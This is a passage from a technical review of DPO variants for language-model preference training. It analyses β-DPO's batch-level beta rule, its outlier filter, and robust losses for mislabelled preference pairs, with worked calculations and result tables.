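| Low gap | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues' results may not support their conclusion that low-gap data are more sensitive to the margin and need a smaller one. Dividing the margin $\gamma$ by beta gives the target difference in average log-probability per token. The best targets were nearly the same, at 0.5 for low-gap data and 0.6 for high-gap data. The low-gap tests covered targets from 0.5 to 3, while the high-gap tests covered only 0.1 to 0.6, so the low-gap win rate may have varied more simply because those runs included much more extreme targets.

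Studies of newer models have mostly varied beta on one dataset at a time. *TrueBrief* (2026), which cites Wu and colleagues' finding as its reason for tuning beta, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write faithful summaries. Its faithfulness score was highest at a beta of 0.5, but varied by less than 2 points between 0.2 and 0.6. In *TPO* (2024), the average accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on mathematics rose from 50.9% to 51.8% as beta fell from 0.5 to 0.01. A beta of 0.5 therefore scored highest in *TrueBrief* but lower than 0.01 in *TPO*. The tasks differ in so many ways that the gap between responses is only one possible reason.

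Finding the best beta for each subset of a dataset would take a full sweep of beta on each one. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to this design. It divides a dataset by how much preferences vary among possible responses to each prompt, and repeats its comparison of the subsets at a beta of 0.01, which tests only whether their ranking changes with beta. The evidence is mixed even on Anthropic HH, the dataset behind the original finding, because the method of Lee and colleagues, which sets a beta for each pair, adjusted beta in the opposite direction from β-DPO.

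## Adjusting beta batch by batch

β-DPO recalculates beta at every training step. Because Wu and colleagues had found that high-gap pairs needed a higher beta than low-gap ones, their rule raises beta when a batch has larger implicit reward margins than usual and lowers it when they are smaller. DPO already computes these margins, so the rule needs no reward model and adds almost no computation.

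### The calibration rule

For each batch, which contains 64 pairs by default, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. Compute each pair's implicit reward margin, $M = \beta_0 h$. The base value $\beta_0$ is 0.1 by default and stays the same throughout training.
2. Move the running mean $M_0$ a tenth of the way towards the batch's mean margin $\bar M$, so that $M_0 \leftarrow 0.9\,M_0 + 0.1\,\bar M$. The 0.9 is called the momentum.
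3. Drop about a fifth of the pairs, mostly those with margins far from $M_0$.
4. Set one beta for the whole batch.
5. Take an ordinary DPO step with that beta.

The formula in the fourth step is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly beta responds to the batch, and an $\alpha$ of zero gives ordinary DPO with a static beta. The table shows the result for a $\beta_0$ of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 and an $M_0$ of 2. The middle column keeps $M_0$ at 2, while the last one updates it first, as the published algorithm does:

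| Batch mean $\bar M$ | Beta with $M_0$ fixed at 2 | Beta after updating $M_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.046 |
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.008 |

Wu and colleagues intend a low beta to allow larger updates on close pairs. But each batch's beta applies to a single training step, so it changes only how strongly that batch affects the model.

Two batches from the table show how the rule changes the update, assuming that $M_0$ is fixed and every pair sits at its batch's mean. In the batch with a mean of 1, the log-ratio margin is 10, and lowering beta to 0.04 cuts each pair's gradient weight from 0.027 to 0.016. In the batch with a mean of 3, the log-ratio margin is 30, and raising beta to 0.16 cuts the weight from 0.0047 to 0.0013. Both changes weaken the update, but the low-margin batch gains influence relative to the other, since its pairs have about 12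 times the weight under the rule and 6 times under a static beta. With Adam, which mostly cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, this relative shift probably matters more than the absolute one.

### When beta turns negative

The formula gives a negative beta whenever the batch mean is more than $1/\alpha$ (1.67 for an $\alpha$ of 0.6) below $M_0$. Rho identifies this as a source of instability. At a beta of −0.02, the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(-0.02h)$. This is the DPO loss at a beta of 0.02 with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, so the step trains the model to prefer the response the rater rejected. In the objective DPO is derived from, a negative beta would also reward the model for moving away from its reference.

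With a fixed $M_0$, a negative beta can become more negative from batch to batch, because it lowers the margins and therefore the next batch's mean. Using a running mean for $M_0$ limits this effect. If the batch mean drops from 2 to 0 and stays there, beta is −0.008 at the first step but positive again at the second, because $M_0$ has moved towards the new mean.

Neither the published formula nor the algorithm sets a minimum for beta. Ecosyste.ms' *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View* reproduces the instructions for the β-DPO code, which ask users to choose only a filtering ratio and $\alpha$. The code could still enforce a floor internally, and one of the paper's own experiments suggests that something did. Wu and colleagues replaced the running mean with various constants and trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH. The last column of this table gives the first beta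 that the formula would produce at an $\alpha$ of 0.6, given that every margin is zero at the start:

| $M_0$ | Win rate (%) | First beta by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.35 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 54.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 53.85 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 55.61 | −0.20 |
| 7 | 53.19 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 56.75 | −0.50 |
| Running mean | 57.07 | 0.10 |

With a constant of 10, the first beta would be negative at every nonzero $\alpha$ tested in the paper (the lowest was 0.2), and training would have moved steadily against the labels. The model instead reached 56.75%, the best result for any constant, so the code probably kept beta above zero or differed from the published formula in some other way. An implementation based on the paper alone should include a positive lower bound on beta.

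Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that using the running mean avoids a search for the right constant. The results also suggest how noisy they are. Raising the constant from 5 to 7 lowered the win rate by 2.4 points, and raising it from 7 to 10 increased the win rate by 3.6 points, with no obvious reason for the dip.

### Results on Pythia models

The main test used Anthropic HH, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent:

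| Method | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, static beta of 0.1 | 26.19 | 42.78 | 51.51 |
| Dynamic beta without the filter | 27.15 | 43.51 | 55.19 |
| β-DPO (dynamic beta and filter) | 30.18 | 48.67 | 57.07 |

The paper's claim of improvements above 10% is relative; in percentage points, β-DPO gained 4.0, 5.9 and 5.6. Dynamic beta alone added 3.7 points for the largest model but no more than 1 point for the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to exploit a changing beta, while smaller ones depend more on the filter. Differences of a point may also be due to chance. If GPT-4 judged 500 answers per model, for instance, each win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

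Wu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 2.0. Performance rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, usually peaking between 0.6 and 1.0, and every nonzero $\alpha$ beat a static beta at base values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Testing three base values provides better evidence than testing 0.1 alone, but the plotted curves are smoothed, which hides the variation between runs, and they tested no base value below 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.3.

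The gains were larger when the models sampled their answers more randomly. At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always picks its most probable next token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. DPO's win rate fell to 25% at temperature 1, while β-DPO's was still 54%. On Reddit TL;DR summaries, β-DPO was the only variant whose win rate stayed above 50% at the temperatures tested. A model that concentrates its probability on good answers loses less from random sampling. Lowering a static beta also does this, at least at DPO's optimum, so a lower static value might have shown some of the same robustness.

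In tests on Anthropic HH, Wu and colleagues also added the rule to three other losses: IPO, KTO (which learns from responses labelled individually as desirable or undesirable) and SPPO (which treats alignment as a game between models). All three improved, with a reported gain of 17.9% for IPO. Beta works differently in IPO, so this gain doesn't confirm the explanation given for DPO.

### Why batches instead of single pairs

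Wu and colleagues argue that giving each pair its own beta makes training unstable because a single outlier can receive an extreme value, whereas averaging over a batch dampens the noise. They tried this approach, the obvious one if pairs differ in quality, by replacing the batch mean in the formula with the pair's own margin.

To test this, they mixed the high-gap and low-gap versions of Anthropic HH in different proportions:

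| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO (%) | Batch-level beta (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17 | 57.68 |
| 20% | 50.56 | 56.15 |
| 30% | 47.95 | 51.25 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 34.92 |

Setting beta pair by pair gave 49.18% at a 10% share and only 16.82% at 40%, well below ordinary DPO. Batch-level beta did best at every share, but both it and DPO lost more than 16 points between 30% and 40%. That drop resembles the breakdown of DPO on purely high-gap data at a beta of 0.1, which a static beta of 0.3 largely avoided. A static beta of 0.3 is therefore the most important comparison to add for the 40% mixture. Wu and colleagues say they tested the full β-DPO algorithm, so some of the batch-level gain may also come from its filter.

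A simple calculation shows why the same formula behaves so differently for pairs and batches. Suppose that the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and that $M_0$ equals their mean. With a $\beta_0$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6, beta then varies around 0.1 as follows:

| Pairs averaged | Standard deviation of beta | Chance of a negative beta |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.015 | Practically zero |
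| 8 | 0.04 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 20% |

Without a floor, pair-level beta would train the model against the label on the fifth of pairs with the lowest margins, including many of the close comparisons that the method is meant to emphasise. This would push their margins down further and widen the distribution of margins. Wu and colleagues observed a wider distribution after pair-level training, which they attribute to outliers receiving betas that were too high or too low. Even with a floor near zero, the low-margin pairs would have almost no influence. The failure at 40% is therefore evidence against applying this linear formula to single pairs, but schemes that keep each pair's beta within sensible limits could behave quite differently.

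The calculation also raises a problem for the batch-level version, because in randomly drawn batches of 64, beta would stay between 0.07 and 0.13 about 95% of the time. Rho objects that a single beta is a compromise for a batch of mixed pairs. A batch with 32 very close pairs and 32 very different ones gets the same beta as a batch of 64 moderately different pairs, and shuffling the data makes nearly every batch a similar mixture. Such small changes in beta, barely related to the quality of any one pair, seem unlikely to produce a gain of several points. Applying the same betas to the batches in random order would show whether matching beta to the batch matters.

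Lee and colleagues object that the result depends on the size of the micro-batch. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, developers split it into micro-batches, compute a gradient for each, and add the gradients before updating the model. The example command in the β-DPO instructions splits a batch of 64 into two parts and runs on four GPUs, so each GPU processes eight pairs at a time. If each GPU used only its own eight pairs to set beta, the standard deviation of beta would be almost three times as large as with the full batch. Two developers using the same batch size could then get different training runs because their hardware differed.

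*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fixes this problem in its reimplementation of β-DPO by computing the mean and standard deviation over the global batch before the update. The reimplementation also leaves the running statistics unchanged during validation, so validation doesn't affect training. The fix requires some extra coordination between GPUs, and it doesn't help with mixed batches.

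### What the running mean removes

Implicit margins generally grow as the model learns, so a large margin late in training may only mean that the model has already learned the pair. With a constant $M_0$, beta would rise over the run even if the data stayed the same. Using a running mean for $M_0$ removes most of this drift. If the average margin rises from 0 to 2 over 500 steps, or 0.004 per step, the running mean lags behind the current average by about nine steps of growth, or 0.036, which raises beta by only 2%.

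However, the same correction stops β-DPO from responding to the differences between datasets that motivated it. If every pair in a dataset has a high gap, $M_0$ soon approaches that dataset's average margin and beta returns to about $\beta_0$. With the default $\beta_0$ of 0.1, that is the value at which ordinary DPO broke down on high-gap data. β-DPO can adjust for batches that differ from recent ones, but it cannot find the right overall beta for a dataset. The developer still has to tune $\beta_0$, and now $\alpha$ as well. Training Pythia-2.8B with β-DPO took about 2 hours 45 minutes on four 80GB A100 GPUs, so trying five values of $\beta_0$ would take nearly 14 hours.

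Lee and colleagues also doubt that implicit margins measure the quality of a pair in the first place. Looking at individual examples, they found that the margins didn't always match the quality of the responses. Wu and colleagues' paper offers a partial answer, because it also tests the rule with margins from two outside reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM. These margins stay fixed during training. The experiments used SimPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

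| Source of margins | Static beta | Pair-level beta | Batch-level beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 44.70 | 43.84 | 45.65 |
| ArmoRM | 53.70 | 49.05 | 54.86 |

Batch-level beta again outperformed pair-level beta, so the poor results of pair-level beta don't depend entirely on using the model being trained to measure its own progress. The gains over a static beta were only about 1 point, though. Margins from a fixed reward model depend only on which pairs are in the batch, so here the rule had no information about training progress.

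Chai avoids some of these problems with DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts beta with two loops. The fast loop multiplies the base beta by $1 + 4\tilde H$, where $\tilde H$ measures the model's uncertainty about the batch. This raises beta on uncertain batches, whereas β-DPO lowers it on batches with small margins. The slow loop tracks a running average of the KL divergence from the reference model and raises the base beta when the divergence exceeds a target. At twice the target divergence, the base rises by 1% per step, so it would double in about 70 steps. DualLoop-DPO also keeps the base between 0.05 and 2, which rules out negative values.

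Unlike β-DPO's running mean, the slow loop lets the base beta settle at a different level for each dataset. But the evidence for DualLoop-DPO is thin. Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs for 120 steps, with one random seed. The result beat β-DPO's in 91.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but in only 63.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best static beta was 0.2, the highest value tested. If $\tilde H$ lies between 0 and 1, the fast loop can raise a base of 0.1 to as much as 0.5, so a static beta above 0.2 might have achieved part of the gain. Each batch also contained only four pairs, which makes any batch statistic noisy.

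### Instruction-tuned models and outside comparisons

For a test on newer models, Wu and colleagues adopted the setup of the SimPO paper and evaluated on AlpacaEval 2. Win rates are in per cent:

| Method | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.98 | 21.60 | 40.44 | 37.38 |
| β-DPO | 23.56 | 20.42 | 43.38 | 38.21 |
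| SimPO | 28.50 | 30.56 | 44.38 | 38.97 |
| SimPO with dynamic beta | 30.48 | 32.13 | 46.03 | 40.18 |

Replacing DPO with β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points for Mistral and 2.9 for Llama. But Mistral's raw win rate fell by 1.2 points, which doesn't fit the β-DPO paper's description of consistent, significant improvements.

The Mistral result also depends on a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 26.8% for ordinary DPO on Mistral, taken from the SimPO paper. That is 5.8 points above Wu and colleagues' DPO run and 3.2 points above β-DPO itself. The setups appear to match, since both used instruction-tuned models and Wu and colleagues state that all their settings follow SimPO's. The Llama results agree closely, with 40.3% in the SimPO paper and 40.44% in Wu and colleagues' paper. On Mistral, SimPO also scored 3.6 points lower in Wu and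 colleagues' tests than in its own paper.

A badly tuned DPO run wouldn't explain why SimPO scored lower too. The starting model, the training data or the evaluation may have differed for Mistral. Wu and colleagues name UltraChat-200k as their dataset, while Lee and colleagues describe the SimPO setup as using UltraFeedback. Until the cause is known, the 23.56% can be compared only with Wu and colleagues' own baseline. It isn't evidence that β-DPO is worse than well-run DPO, or that it would improve on a baseline of 26.8%.

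Other groups have found smaller gains. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports length-controlled win rates for β-DPO that are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 points above DPO's in three comparisons. In two of those comparisons, adding dynamic beta to SimPO raised its win rate by 0.5 and 0.1 points.

*LSC-DPO* (2026) provides a more useful test because it varies the base beta for both methods. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

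| Base beta | DPO | β-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

At the usual default beta of 0.1, β-DPO's win rate was 2.1 points higher than DPO's, a gain similar to those in the original paper. But lowering DPO's static beta to 0.01 raised its win rate by 10.5 points, and at that setting DPO beat β-DPO by 2.6 points. β-DPO's win rate also varied by almost 10 points with the base beta, as expected, since its rule keeps beta close to the base value.

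The comparison is limited because *LSC-DPO* also proposes a rival method, and because both DPO and β-DPO did best at the lowest beta tested, so an even lower value might have changed the order. A low base beta also weakens the adjustment rule. Since $M = \beta_0 h$, the same log-ratio margins produce values of $M$ one-tenth as large at a base of 0.01 as at 0.1, so beta hardly changes if $\alpha$ stays the same. β-DPO's deficit at 0.01 may therefore come mostly from the pairs that its filter discards.

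Rho writes the β-DPO formula with the log-ratio margin $h$ in place of $M$, which makes every adjustment ten times as large at a base beta of 0.1 unless $\alpha$ is reduced to match. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a batch mean only 0.17 below $M_0$, in Wu and colleagues' units, would then make beta negative. If Rho's experiments used this version with the original $\alpha$, their results would understate how well β-DPO works.

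## Filtering outlier pairs

β-DPO sets beta from a batch's average implicit reward margin, which a handful of unusual pairs can shift. Wu and colleagues plotted the margins that Pythia-2.8B gives to the training pairs in Anthropic HH and found long tails in both directions. A pair with a margin far above average is already obvious to the model, so it has little left to teach. When the margin is strongly negative, the model ranks the two responses the other way, and the label may be wrong.

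The two kinds of outlier push beta in opposite directions. In a batch of 64 pairs whose mean margin is 2, the same as the running mean $M_0$, replacing five pairs at 2 with pairs at −2.5 lowers the batch mean by 0.35. With a base beta of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 and $M_0$ held at 2, beta drops to 0.079, so probable label errors lower beta just as close comparisons would. Replacing the same five pairs with pairs at 5 would instead raise beta to 0.114.

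Obvious and mislabelled pairs also affect the gradient differently. The saturation factor is 0.007 at a margin of 5, so an obvious pair distorts beta but adds little to the gradient. At a margin of −2.5 the factor is 0.92, so a mislabelled pair both distorts beta and pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

### How the filter draws pairs

β-DPO's filter gives each pair a weight from a normal curve centred on $M_0$:

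$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(M_i - M_0)^2}{2\sigma_M^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_M$ is a running estimate of the margins' standard deviation, updated the same way as $M_0$. The algorithm then uses these weights to sample 80% of the batch without replacement, and trains on the sampled pairs. For a batch of 64, that is 51 pairs.

The table uses $M_0 = 2$ and $\sigma_M = 1.5$. The survival chances hold if the batch's margins follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

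| Margin | Standard deviations from $M_0$ | Relative weight | Chance of staying in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 93% |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.607 | 81% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.135 | 31% |
| −2.5 | 3 | 0.011 | 3% |

A pair at 5 has about a seventh of the weight of a typical pair, but the filter keeps it nearly a third of the time. The filter has to keep 51 pairs, so after it has drawn most of the typical ones, it also draws some low-weight pairs.

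The quota also removes many ordinary pairs. Of the 13 pairs that the filter drops, only two or three on average are more than two standard deviations from $M_0$, and about four are within one. Wu and colleagues say the three-sigma rule inspired the filter, but that rule would count only about one normally distributed pair in 370 as an outlier, or about one pair every six batches.

Outliers can also weaken the filter, because the algorithm updates $M_0$ and $\sigma_M$ from the whole batch before it drops any pairs. If five of every 64 pairs had a margin of −2.5, $M_0$ would settle near 1.65 and $\sigma_M$ near 1.9, which would raise the weight of those pairs from 0.011 to about 0.09. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so the filter can only discard pairs at random.

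### What the filter adds

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on its own, with beta fixed at 0.1. On Anthropic HH it raised the 410M Pythia model's win rate from 26.19% to 29.03% and the 2.8B model's from 51.51% to 53.42%. The table compares these gains with those from the other half of the method, in percentage points over ordinary DPO:

| Change | 410M | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | +2.8 | +1.9 |
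| Dynamic beta only | +1.0 | +3.7 |
| Both | +4.0 | +5.6 |

The separate gains add up almost exactly to the combined one, so the filter seems to help mainly by changing which pairs the model trains on. If it worked mainly by protecting beta from outliers, the combined gain should be larger than the sum of the separate ones. Differences this small could also be due to chance, however.

Wu and colleagues report that the filter made more difference on Reddit TL;DR, which they attribute to noisier labels there. That is plausible, but they don't report a comparison with discarding a random fifth of each batch, which would show whether the choice of pairs matters. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on UltraFeedback, dropping either the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins or the same number of pairs at random.

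In another experiment, Wu and colleagues sorted the pairs in each batch by gradient and compared three ways of removing a fifth of them: dropping the pairs with the largest gradients (the head), those with the smallest (the tail), or a tenth of the batch from each end. Removing the head worked best. They explain that these pairs have the smallest differences between chosen and rejected responses and are especially likely to have flipped labels. Yet in the same paper they call pairs with small differences high-quality and informative, and lower beta to learn more from them.

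Part of the conflict comes from using "small" for both margins near zero and the most negative margins. The most negative margins generally produce the largest gradients, and there are probably enough negative margins to make up the whole head. The Dr. DPO paper (Wu et al.) reports that a DPO-trained Pythia-2.8B ranked about 36% of held-out HH pairs against their labels. β-DPO makes one pass through the data and measures each pair's margin before training on it, so a similar share of its training pairs should have negative margins late in the run. Removing the head would then mostly remove pairs that the model ranks against their labels, and leave those with margins near zero in place.

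However, the beta formula doesn't make this distinction. It uses signed margins, so a pair at −2.5 lowers beta more than a true near-tie at zero does. The default filter also removes pairs from both ends, like the variant that did worse than removing the head alone. *P²-DPO* (2026) still uses a two-sided filter, keeping the central 95% of its pairs, ranked by how strongly the reference model favours the chosen response.

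Wu and colleagues use the symbol $\rho$ inconsistently, which matters to anyone tuning the filter. In the description of the method, $\rho$ is the share of pairs kept, with a default of 0.8. In the sensitivity test, the best values are 0.3 for the 2.8B model and 0.5 for the 410M model, and they conclude that smaller models need stricter filtering. This conclusion makes sense only if $\rho$ is the share removed in that test. The code instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces use a "filtering ratio" of 0.2, which matches the default if it means the share removed.

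On that reading, the smaller model did best when the filter removed half of every batch. Both models trained on the same dataset, with the same wrong labels, so the filter must be doing more than removing label errors. Perhaps it also removes pairs that are too hard for the smaller model.

### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Other methods keep the suspect pairs and limit the damage they do. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has been flipped with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss with the two responses swapped. Their method, rDPO, uses

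$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Subtracting the swapped loss cancels the average effect of the flips, so the expected loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. With enough ratings, rDPO therefore restores the original target margins for both strongly and weakly preferred responses, which no single beta can do.

In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the correction needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, or about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

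rDPO also doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In the gradient, it adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every pair's saturation factor, so each pair pushes the model harder toward its labeled preference, whether or not the label is correct. At a flip rate of 10%, the addition is 0.125, and it doesn't shrink as the margin grows. With a single label per pair, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows, which worsens a weakness that DPO already has. An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds a share of the loss with the labels swapped instead of subtracting it. This gives every pair a finite target margin, as if a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of raters had agreed with the label.

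In practice, developers don't know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic HH and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. They chose the flip rate using rDPO's results and used the same value for cDPO, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage.

### Reweighting pairs by their loss

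Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that falls as its loss rises. Its loss for $N$ pairs with DPO losses $\mathcal{L}_i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\mathcal{L}_i/\beta'}\right)$$

Each pair's weight is $e^{-\mathcal{L}_i/\beta'}$ divided by the average of that quantity. The new parameter $\beta'$ controls how strongly the method lowers the weight of pairs with high losses, and is not directly connected to beta. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.4 and 0.6 at the default $\beta'$ of 1, but 2.0 and almost zero at a $\beta'$ of 0.1. A very large $\beta'$ gives ordinary DPO.

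*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a modified loss with a filter. It adds a term to the DPO loss and rescales the sum. The term is $\alpha$ times $\sigma(-M)$, the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. This $\alpha$, which is 14 in the main experiments, is unrelated to β-DPO's scaling factor. Between rounds of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest losses.

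The table shows how strongly pairs with different margins influence training under each method, relative to a pair with a margin of zero. The filter column averages over the filter's random draws, with $M_0 = 2$ and $\sigma_M = 1.5$ as before.

| Margin | DPO | β-DPO's filter | rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | ROPO's loss, $\alpha = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
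| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

DPO and rDPO give the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Dr. DPO and ROPO give these pairs less weight than others, but do not exclude them almost completely, as the filter does.

The two methods are more alike than their derivations suggest. At a $\beta'$ of 1, Dr. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of the average $\sigma(M)$. That average is highest exactly when the average of ROPO's extra term, $\sigma(-M)$, is lowest. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses of this kind, which they call symmetric because the losses for the two possible labels add up to a constant. For $\sigma(-M)$ the constant is 1. If a model's average loss on clean labels is $A$, random flips change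 it to

$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(1-A) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

The model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest loss on noisy ones, and training doesn't require knowing the flip rate. But a symmetric loss doesn't preserve the strength of a preference. Its optimum gives the majority's choice a probability of 100%, whether 60% or 99% of raters agreed. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly to soften this effect.

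In the Dr. DPO paper's own test, with 40% of HH labels flipped, Pythia-2.8B reached a win rate of 61.7% with Dr. DPO, 53.5% with rDPO and 49.0% with DPO. On the original labels, the win rates were 56.7%, 52.2% and 54.4%. Dr. DPO's win rate was therefore 5 points higher with the much worse labels, even though the share of test pairs it ranked correctly fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. The win rates are probably too noisy to measure the gain precisely. In an outside test, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models to write reward functions for prioritising health workers. Dr. DPO earned between 2% and 5% more reward than DPO at three noise levels, and the paper's own method did clearly better than both at the highest noise level.

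Liang and colleagues compared ROPO with DPO and rDPO using two 7B models and three datasets. Without artificially flipped labels, rDPO scored below DPO in all six combinations, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored above DPO in all six, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. ROPO beat both methods throughout. The largest gap between ROPO and DPO was for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, where ROPO had a win rate of 79.2% and DPO 35.2%.

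They call the filter the most effective part of ROPO, but their ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback points to the loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding the filter raised it to 88.1%. With 20% flipped, the loss added 1.4 points and the filter 0.6. On the original labels, the loss and filter together scored 1.2 points below DPO, so this protection can cost something when the data are fairly clean. (That DPO score came from an already published model, not from a run of their own.)

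### Wrong labels, hard pairs and minority views

Rho objects that β-DPO's filter discards potentially useful training signals, and proposes a method that keeps every pair. The objection is reasonable because a negative margin shows only that the model's ranking of the two responses differs from the label. The label may be wrong, but the model may also have more to learn, or the rater may hold an unusual view.

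Liang and colleagues tested how well a loss-based filter finds flipped labels by training Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with some labels flipped and checking the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. With the DPO loss, about 34% of these pairs had flipped labels, compared with 60% with the ROPO loss. A high DPO loss means a low margin, so a filter that removed the pairs with the lowest margins would have discarded mostly pairs whose labels hadn't been flipped. β-DPO may do somewhat better because it filters pairs before its model has trained on them, whereas Liang and colleagues' model could already have memorised the wrong labels.

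Separating the two groups perfectly is often impossible. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs with one label each requires margins of order $\log n$. A likely reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest rater still picks the worse response with probability of about $e^{-m}$ when the true margin $m$ is large, so $n$ pairs contain about $ne^{-m}$ honest labels that favor the worse response. That number falls below one only when $m$ exceeds $\log n$, which is about 12 for the 170,000 dialogues in Anthropic HH.

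Clean and flipped pairs become harder to tell apart as noise increases. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a small network to weight pairs by their reliability. The network gave clean and flipped pairs clearly different weights on TL;DR when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, but nearly the same weights on HH at 40%. Because of this uncertainty, Luo and colleagues reduce the weight only of pairs whose labels the model contradicts, and leave the rest at full weight. In their language-model experiments, the win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%.

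Even correctly labelled hard pairs may not help ordinary DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models on subsets of 5,000 pairs and got lower AlpacaEval 2 win rates from pairs with smaller score gaps. It still argues against simply discarding them, citing earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made models less trustworthy. A general win rate could easily miss that loss of trustworthiness. Instead of discarding the difficult pairs, the paper trains on the easier ones first.

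Minority preferences are a more serious problem for a margin-based filter. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked margins while training GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on data with conflicting opinions. Margins for majority preferences rose, while those for minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. β-DPO's filter would treat these minority pairs like label errors. Dropping them would also remove the only updates that raise their margins, making the filter even more likely to drop later pairs that express the same view.

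ROPO includes a step that is meant to recover some of what its filter loses. For each discarded pair, the model generates new answers to the same prompt. Liang and colleagues pair these with the original responses, always treating the original as the better one, and add back the pair with the lowest loss. On UltraFeedback, this step raised the score by 1.6 points with the original labels but lowered it by 0.4 points with 40% of the labels flipped. The step keeps the prompt but not the disputed preference. Asking the same rater to judge the discarded pair again would be a better check, because a careless mistake should often disappear the second time, while a real minority preference should remain.

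## Setting beta pair by pair from the model's own outputs

β-DPO adjusts beta for whole batches because its formula failed when Wu and colleagues applied it to single pairs. Lee and colleagues return to single pairs with a different rule. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how well the model would separate a pair's two responses if training had used a slightly lower or higher beta. It then moves the pair's beta in the direction that improves the separation.

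### The test and the rule

The method starts from the current beta and a small number ε, which is 0.01 in the main experiments. The two alternatives are

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

At a beta of 0.1, these are 0.0990 and 0.1010. The separation $z$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

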